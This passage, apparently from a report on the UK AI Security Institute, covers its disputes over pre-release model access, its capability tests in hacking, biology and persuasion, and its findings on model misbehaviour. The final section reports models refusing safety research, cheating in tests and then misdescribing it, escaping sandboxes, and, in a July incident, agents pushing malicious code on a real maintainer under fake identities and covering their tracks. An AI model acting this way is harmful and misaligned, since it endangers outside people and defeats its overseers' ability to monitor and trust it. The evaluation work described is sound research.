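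Companies could also reasonably object to repeating the same tests for several governments. Two governments can avoid most of the repetition by working together. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and they did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that autumn. They worked together again in 2025 with Anthropic and OpenAI. The objection would be stronger if ten countries each wanted a separate week to test every model.

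Meta's complaint was about which country had authority over it, but AISI was asking for voluntary cooperation, so Meta had no British regulation to comply with. Meta was also not among the five companies that Axios listed in May 2026 as having agreements with CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, which suggests that its objection may not have been only to foreign testers.

### What did companies lose by not cooperating?

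The companies lost some good publicity when Politico, Fortune and TIME ran critical stories, and MPs took up Politico's findings within weeks. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published in May, called the reported lack of access "if accurate, a major concern". According to a committee press release on Wired-Gov, the MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and report its reasons. Computer Weekly reported that they also asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested.

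The government has not publicly named any company that refused access, though being named would have embarrassed the company. SCL, an association of technology lawyers, summarised the official reply in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), which mentions plans for legislation but no list of refusals.

The open letter put pressure on one company, Google. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies, but had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. In early 2024, Google DeepMind had reportedly been the only developer giving AISI models before release. The letter therefore targeted one of AISI's more cooperative partners, and not the companies with worse or unknown records.

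Google also kept the government's favour. Less than four months after the letter, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would expand its partnership with AISI beyond testing to include research, and share proprietary models, data and ideas. An MP later said that Google had given AISI Gemini 3 before its release. The criticism may have encouraged this cooperation, but Google had shared earlier Gemini models with AISI before the letter, so it may just have returned to its normal practice.

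A company that leaves AISI out can still advertise outside testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. Google could cite its three private testers when reporters asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro. No company paid a fine or had to delay a launch for giving AISI access late or not at all.

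## What happened when the US government asked for models to be held back?

In 2024 and 2025, companies decided whether AISI saw a model in time. In 2026 the US government began to influence that decision. It restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. By late September it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. It reportedly dropped the request in October.

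### Export controls and partner lists

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic would work with the US government to offer it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later Anthropic suspended both models because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's page on the models' system card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

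The directive covered foreign users, but Anthropic switched the models off worldwide, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). It may have done so because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Jones reported that the US Department of Commerce worried people could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. After a government review, it offered Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

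AISI still tested Mythos 5, as well as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later in the summer. So the export controls did not stop AISI from testing Anthropic's models, but Anthropic had learned that the US government could cut off its foreign users within days of a launch.

In July the White House took a larger part in choosing who could use new models. Anthropic gave its strongest cyber models to partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) said that both partner lists now needed government approval. Its source was a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which also said that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies'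 releases, and the White House called participation voluntary. That may be formally true, but companies deciding whether to volunteer in July knew what had happened to Anthropic in June.

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's system card describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 lets approved users do some of the cyber and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad.

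About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the FT's claim that no company had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch, but Google had done so with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. British officials worried more about what might follow than about this one model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a fear that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

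AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only with the model's safeguards on. AISI had also missed the chance to influence the launch. Anthropic wrote in the system card that outside testers' results contribute to its launch decisions, and it cited METR, an American nonprofit, on the model's ability to do AI research.

AISI's tests would have been especially useful for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and had found the model among the best it had tested at finishing side tasks undetected. AISI had spent the previous year looking for hidden sabotage in Claude models.

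OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1, and AISI did test Astra. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the testing took place before public release, according to The Next Web. This claim comes from the government rather than OpenAI, but it is the clearest evidence on the timing, which other press reports left open. OpenAI gave Astra its "critical" rating for cyber capability, so AISI was still receiving at least some models with dangerous skills.

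Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had treated Mythos 5.1 differently. The limit to American organisations does not fully explain it because, as Ticong points out, Mythos 5 had the same limit and AISI tested it. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after an incident in AISI's own tests. That pause might explain the missing cyber results, but AISI could still have run its sabotage tests, and Anthropic had given American testers access.

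The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 in early September after months of talks. A general restriction on foreigners is therefore a more likely reason for Britain's lack of access than a quarrel between Anthropic and AISI.

### The request becomes public

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met President Donald Trump at the United Nations in New York the same day. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy.

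There is little doubt that the White House made the request, because both US and British officials confirmed it. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. De Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

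It is less clear when the White House made the request. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but some later accounts say that the White House made the request that month and that Anthropic then withheld the model. Either the White House asked earlier, or Anthropic held the model back before anyone asked. Politico was more careful, and wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

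The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The second was that the developers were American, and reviewing their models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some force for a model like Mythos 5.1. If a model is very good at finding ways into computer networks, defenders benefit from time to repair the networks before more people can use the model. The argument is weaker for models that a company is about to sell to the public, because a short test by an allied government adds little to the risk of a general release. It also does not explain why AISI had to wait until the Americans finished, since the two governments' institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in 2024.

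AISI had tested Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Astra that summer. The official's claim fits those cases only if American testers had finished early enough to leave AISI some time before each launch. A rule that the US government goes first can have the same effect on pre-deployment testing as a ban, because AISI has no time left if the American review ends on launch day.

The official's position also resembles the strict reading of the Bletchley statement. Britain had relied on a more generous practice that the US government had never promised to continue.

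### Did AISI see Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna?

AISI probably did not test these three models before their launch, but no one has confirmed this. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to the companies' new models, and that Opus 5.5 was the second model Anthropic had declined to submit within a month. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

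The report is inconsistent on two points. Kelly's headline says the companies "could" withhold models, but the article says AISI "won't" get them. The article also names three models and then says US officials wanted to review "both". All three models had already been out for two days when Politico published the story, so a request to wait for an American review could no longer delay AISI's access to the versions on sale.

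If OpenAI did keep Sol and Luna from AISI, it changed its practice within three weeks of letting AISI test Astra. That would point to the White House as the cause, since nothing suggests that OpenAI had fallen out with AISI in the meantime.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Reuters summarised the story in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), and got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the Telegraph said that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister.

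Narayan gave the government's account in a written statement to Parliament the next day. He said the government had worked with the companies and the US government "over the last few weeks" to retain AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to meetings at the UN General Assembly in New York. He did not say that AISI had lost access to any models, though "retain" overstates its access if it had missed Mythos 5.1 and possibly three others. He also did not say what Britain had offered in return, or whether the US government had put anything in writing.

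Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence that the reversal had taken effect. Politico had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, as the companies that received the request, so AISI might have been testing a Google model even without the reversal. Narayan also did not say whether AISI had started testing Argon before its release.

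The reversal allowed companies to share models but did not require them to. It is not known whether AISI tested Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the later Gemini 4 models before their release, or whether Anthropic has since given AISI Mythos 5.1. AISI and the companies do not announce every test, so the lack of an announcement would not mean that these models went untested.

### A brief interruption, or proof of dependence?

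One can see the episode as a short disruption that diplomacy repaired. The stated American policy was to test first, which did not rule out British tests afterwards, and AISI tested Astra in the same period. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI got its access back after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, at 40 days from the release of Mythos 5.1 to the Telegraph's story. Forty days is short for a dispute between governments, but long enough to miss several launches.

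Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", The Next Web reported. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. American officials might therefore see early access for a British-led group of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. In his view, a British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious".

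The Next Web suggested that if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release, withholding Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception rather than a policy. The next model was Opus 5.5, and Anthropic reportedly withheld that too. The models released since the reversal would be a fairer test of current practice, but it is not known whether AISI has had access to them.

The evidence so far suggests that AISI's access depends on the US government. That access reportedly came back because the White House changed its mind, not because Anthropic or OpenAI did. Anthropic had given AISI more models than any other company is known to have, and OpenAI had given it Astra only weeks earlier. Yet Politico reported that neither company objected to the American request, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

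The companies had good reason to put the US government's requests ahead of the UK's. The US government had shown in June that it could also issue orders, and it had a say in which customers could use the companies' most powerful products. AISI could not apply comparable pressure. For an unreleased American model, it therefore needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's as well.

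McBride's forecast still goes further than the evidence. The White House gave way within weeks, which suggests that keeping AISI out was not a high priority. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than the American CAISI. If he is right, the US government would also lose useful test results by shutting AISI out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's more modest conclusion, that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, is easier to defend.

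The two governments also still disagree about regulation. At the UN, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. The day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan was due to say in a speech that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Access could also become tied to disputes unrelated to AI testing. Preston Byrne, a lawyer commenting from the American side, wrote that Britain might see American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". He was speaking only for himself, but a US administration that agreed with him could act on that view without a new law, since a request was enough in September.

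## What did its tests show about what models can do?

AISI acknowledged in December 2025 that for two years it had shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies. That month it published its first public overview of them, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI has published much more since, mostly about hacking, and models have improved so quickly that the report now describes an earlier generation.

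### The position at the end of 2025

AISI based the report on tests of more than 30 models. Testers usually ran each task ten times per model and averaged the results. AISI published only combined results, without naming models or companies, so readers could see the general trend but not check a particular developer's product.

AISI sorted its hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time at apprentice-level tasks, which call for one to three years of professional experience. Two years later the best models succeeded half the time. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually take a person ten years or more to learn to do. AISI also estimated how long a task could be, in expert working time, for a model to have an even chance of completing it. This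 length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The working times were experts' estimates, not measurements.

AISI had a firmer human baseline in biology and chemistry. It put more than 280 open-ended questions on each subject to people with PhDs or similar professional experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher, which implies a score of about 61%. On questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models over 80%. Other AI models marked these answers, and AISI was still working out how far to trust their marking.

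AISI also asked models to write laboratory instructions, which it scored out of ten. A score below five meant that an essential component was missing. Models first passed that mark in late 2024, and AISI checked some of the instructions in a real laboratory. Models were weaker at designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences online but struggled to join them in the right order.

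In one experiment, non-experts wrote instructions for viral recovery, a procedure for obtaining live virus, with either a frontier model or only the internet to help them. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would imply a success rate of about 54% in the model group. This is strong evidence that models help people with the written part of the work. AISI's evidence on laboratory work was thinner. It reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gave no figures, and the heavier users may have been more diligent.

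AISI tested autonomy, the ability to work without human guidance, with software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour. Models completed fewer than 5% of them in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. AISI also tested skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. On 11 such tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time in summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The tests were simplified versions of the real actions, so a high score did not mean that a model could copy itself in practice.

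A model might also do badly in a test on purpose. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of this and found none, though its method relied on what models wrote.

Companies gave AISI some models before release or with different safeguards, but AISI did not say which results depended on this privileged access. Other testers could have reproduced most of the trends with public models, since nearly all the models were on sale by the time the report appeared. Dangerous biology is the most likely exception, because a public model may refuse to answer. Unlike most outsiders, AISI also had a large set of private tests and experts to compare the models with. But it often could not train a model further, as a determined attacker might, and it warned that it may have underestimated what the models could do.

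### How AISI builds and scores a cyber range

Most of AISI's hacking tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests one or two skills, whereas a real attack on a company may need dozens of steps across many computers, and an early mistake can block the rest.

A cyber range tests the whole sequence of steps in an attack. AISI connects virtual computers into a network like a company's, and in its early ranges it planted weaknesses that formed a route to the goal. The model starts with some access to the network and has to explore it, steal passwords, move from one computer to the next and recover when something fails. Software records how far the model gets.

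AISI's best-known range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. A model's score is the share of steps it completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers told a model whether it had reached the final goal but gave it no sign of partial progress. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery.

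The early ranges were easier than most real targets because no staff were watching for intruders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

### Range results in 2026

In March 2026 AISI published a study of seven models on these two ranges. No model had yet completed either one, but within weeks at least one model had, as the table shows.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | Published | Could ordinary customers use the model? |
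|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average 16 of 32 steps) | April 2026 | Yes |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) | April 2026 | No |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 | No |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 | Yes |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None | April 2026 | No |
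| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 | Yes, but only with safeguards |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | December 2026 | Yes, but only with safeguards |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 | Yes, but only with safeguards |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". It also succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had some access to them. AISI drew no conclusion about whether it could break into well-defended networks, because it had not tested that. The first version of the model failed "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so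 the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs, up from three of ten for the earlier version. With so few runs, that rise could be chance, but the newer version also completed the other range, which no earlier model had done. A test of one version can therefore go out of date while the model's name stays the same. AISI needed Anthropic's consent for both findings because the public could not use Mythos Preview.

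GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete "The Last Ones". AISI took this as a sign that the improvement was not confined to one company's models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were too close to rank. The technology site gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. But AISI's figure for Mythos Preview a few weeks earlier had been 73%, perhaps because it used different tasks or runs. A customer could have tried GPT-5.5 on a similar range without asking OpenAI, though the model's safeguards might have stopped the attack partway.

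### Is progress speeding up?

Ranges are expensive to build, and two of them could not show a trend over several years, so AISI uses its larger collection of short tasks for that. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the longest tasks a model completes reliably. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

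In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of starting date. The Trends Report followed models from early 2023, while the newer estimate begins in late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason step by step. The newer estimate is still fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and METR found a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. METR's result also suggests that outsiders could have seen the general trend without AISI's access to unreleased models.

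The evidence is much weaker for the newest models. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Once a model passes a test's hardest tasks, the test can't measure further improvement, so AISI needed a harder one.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a range that it expected to last. On 1 December 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they finished.

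Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped AISI build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its design. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network has three separate systems for managing accounts and permissions, one each for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. It also encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs software that blocks known attacks.

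The model began on a computer with hacking tools but had no password for the company's systems. AISI told it to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account on the research network, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. The model had to find its own method. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

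GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines used the best-run figures, and some contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this contrast compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. The published results do not include a time for human attackers, so they do not show how the models compare with a skilled team.

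The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate would be a large increase from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July and which failed every attempt.

The security company Irregular found a smaller jump between the same generations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any from the most difficult group. Irregular's tests used real software and hardware, so AISI's perfect scores partly reflect the particular network it built. But both testers found a clear improvement, and AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the top level of the company's scale.

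AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to make this finding. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release and with its cyber safeguards off. The dates show that AISI was receiving unreleased OpenAI models again within five weeks of the reported American reversal in October.

### What happens outside the simulation?

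AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that should block the same requests from the public. In a statement about other cyber tests, quoted by Mobile Europe, AISI said that it chooses such settings to assess a model's maximum capability and that nobody can buy the models in that form. OpenAI offers approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less, so the test is closer to how they can use the model.

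The models also had an unintended advantage. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The test is therefore better evidence of how a model takes over a network from within than of how it gets in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range.

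Several other features made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company's network. No security team was watching, so AISI did not learn whether the models could avoid being caught. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But Zero Energy also gave the models fewer ways in than a real company would, because it had no employees to trick, no forgotten old software and no cloud services to attack. AISI also did not test how much more a skilled human could achieve by guiding the model.

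AISI has done some work on real systems. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of AISI's own cloud computers. This was closer to ordinary conditions than a simulated network, but the models were helping the owners find faults, which is easier than attacking a system that someone is actively defending.

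Real attackers have mostly used AI for less ambitious work. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that none exploited new weaknesses. The attackers used free hacking software with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do than of what they do now. The NCSC still responded on the day AISI published the result, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

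### How scores depend on computing power

A model can score badly because it lacks a skill or because the tester stopped it too soon. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. More tokens let a model reason for longer, try more commands and recover from more mistakes, but they cost more.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them AISI researchers, measured how much the token limit matters. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five attempts at each task in tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with limits ten to a thousand times higher than usual. They allowed five million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, where testers commonly allow about 64,000. They also included AISI's earlier hacking results, some from runs of up to 100 million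 tokens on "The Last Ones".

Larger budgets substantially raised scores in hacking, mathematics, general knowledge and some software tasks, but helped less in the other tests. Newer models gained the most. Testing with a small budget can therefore hide progress, because two generations of a model may get similar scores even though the newer one would do far better with a larger budget.

In these experiments, models could submit an answer many times, and in half of the runs the testers told them whether each answer was right. This makes some of the scores hard to apply to ordinary use, since nobody tells a doctor's chatbot that its first diagnosis was wrong. Such feedback is more realistic for hacking, because an attacker who tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works.

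A model's performance also depends on the software around it. For the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave one model, which raised the model's hacking score by almost ten percentage points. The model then needed about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate.

AISI sets different token limits for different tests. To measure its trend in task length, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a length. It allows far more on the ranges. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", so its three completions out of ten were not its best possible result. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have solved Zero Energy with a larger budget or different instructions.

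A limited budget makes AISI's results more likely to understate what models can do. Cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations, can inflate scores if testers do not notice it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which cost less than a day of a professional's time. At that price, a criminal group that got past the safeguards could afford to try many times.

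### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, so defenders have roughly as long to prepare as these models take to catch up with the leading closed models.

The Trends Report put this gap at four to eight months, but the figures came from other organisations. The four-month figure came from an index of general tests by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, and the eight-month figure from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. To explain the difference, AISI suggested that developers of open models may train more heavily for well-known tests, or that their models may struggle more with long tasks.

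In July 2026 AISI published its own comparison of how well open-weight and closed models can hack. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models from Chinese developers, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI could do most of this work without privileged access, although the safeguards on closed models already on sale might lower their scores.

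In a preliminary joint assessment published the same month, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. This fits the general comparison, and these tests needed no privileged access either.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will match it between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI's comparison ended before the jump in ability that Zero Energy revealed, and open models may take longer to catch up on attacks with many steps. But Zero Energy gives organisations a reason to improve their defences even if OpenAI's safeguards work perfectly.

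### Can models change people's minds?

AISI's study of political persuasion, which *Science* published on 4 December 2025, measured how much conversations with AI models changed people's views. Participants gave their views on a political issue before and after talking with a model, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group.

To find out what makes a model persuasive, the researchers gave open-source models of different sizes the same training in conversation. Larger models changed people's views more. Training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger, and small models with this training could be about as persuasive as much bigger ones. The researchers also tested closed models from frontier developers, but relied on outside estimates of their size because the companies keep it secret.

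The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with checkable facts, but it also made the models less accurate, particularly the most persuasive ones. This suggests that people respond to arguments that sound well informed even when some of the facts are wrong. The experiments do not show that models are changing election results, since people choose whether to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a change of opinion after one conversation may not last.

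A companion study looked at how people use chatbots in practice. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In two randomised trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. AISI noted that other researchers had found more misinformation, so the question remains open. The results are compatible with the *Science* study, because answering a voter's questions does not usually involve trying to persuade them.

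Neither study needed a company's permission, so AISI could go on with this research even if every developer stopped giving it early access.

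## What did it find about models breaking rules, including in its own tests?

AISI measures what models can do and also tests whether they stay within the limits of a task when nobody has asked them to go further. In 2026 it found little deliberate sabotage but a lot of rule-breaking. In July, some of the rule-breaking in one of AISI's own tests reached real people.

### Sabotage and cheating

AISI looked for sabotage of safety research by Claude Opus 4.5, and also by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four. An AI grader flagged some records as suspicious, but every one in the sample that researchers read was a false alarm.

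The institute found that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often openly declined to help with safety research, for instance when it would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. A researcher can see a refusal, so it is less dangerous than sabotage, but it could still slow a company's safety work.

When these two models reasoned before answering, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The simulation itself was convincing, since on ordinary programming tasks the best model could tell AISI's simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, probably because of their subject matter. In AISI's follow-up in April 2026, Mythos Preview sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way.

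Cheating was much more common. In its cyber tests, AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. On 21 July it published results for five models, each tested in 475 runs, and all five had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the models in between are too close to rank.

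Some models searched the web for answers. Others got round the limits of the sandbox, the isolated computer they were working on, or probed the testing software. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. Testers therefore have to read the records of what a model did and cannot rely on the model's own account.

### The July incident

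Four days after AISI published those results, agents in another of its cyber tests began to act against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. They had also given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. Both were normal for AISI's cyber tests at the time.

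AISI counted 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people, and one left accounts and instructions online that agents in later runs found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the model had used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the range, and had briefly placed attack code on the public internet in a set-up that did not work.

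AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. None of the most serious attempts succeeded, but the agents deceived strangers and took up their time. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. For example, one member of the public opened the malicious code, but suspected what it was and did so in an isolated environment.

AISI's security team discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then the activity had gone on for three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

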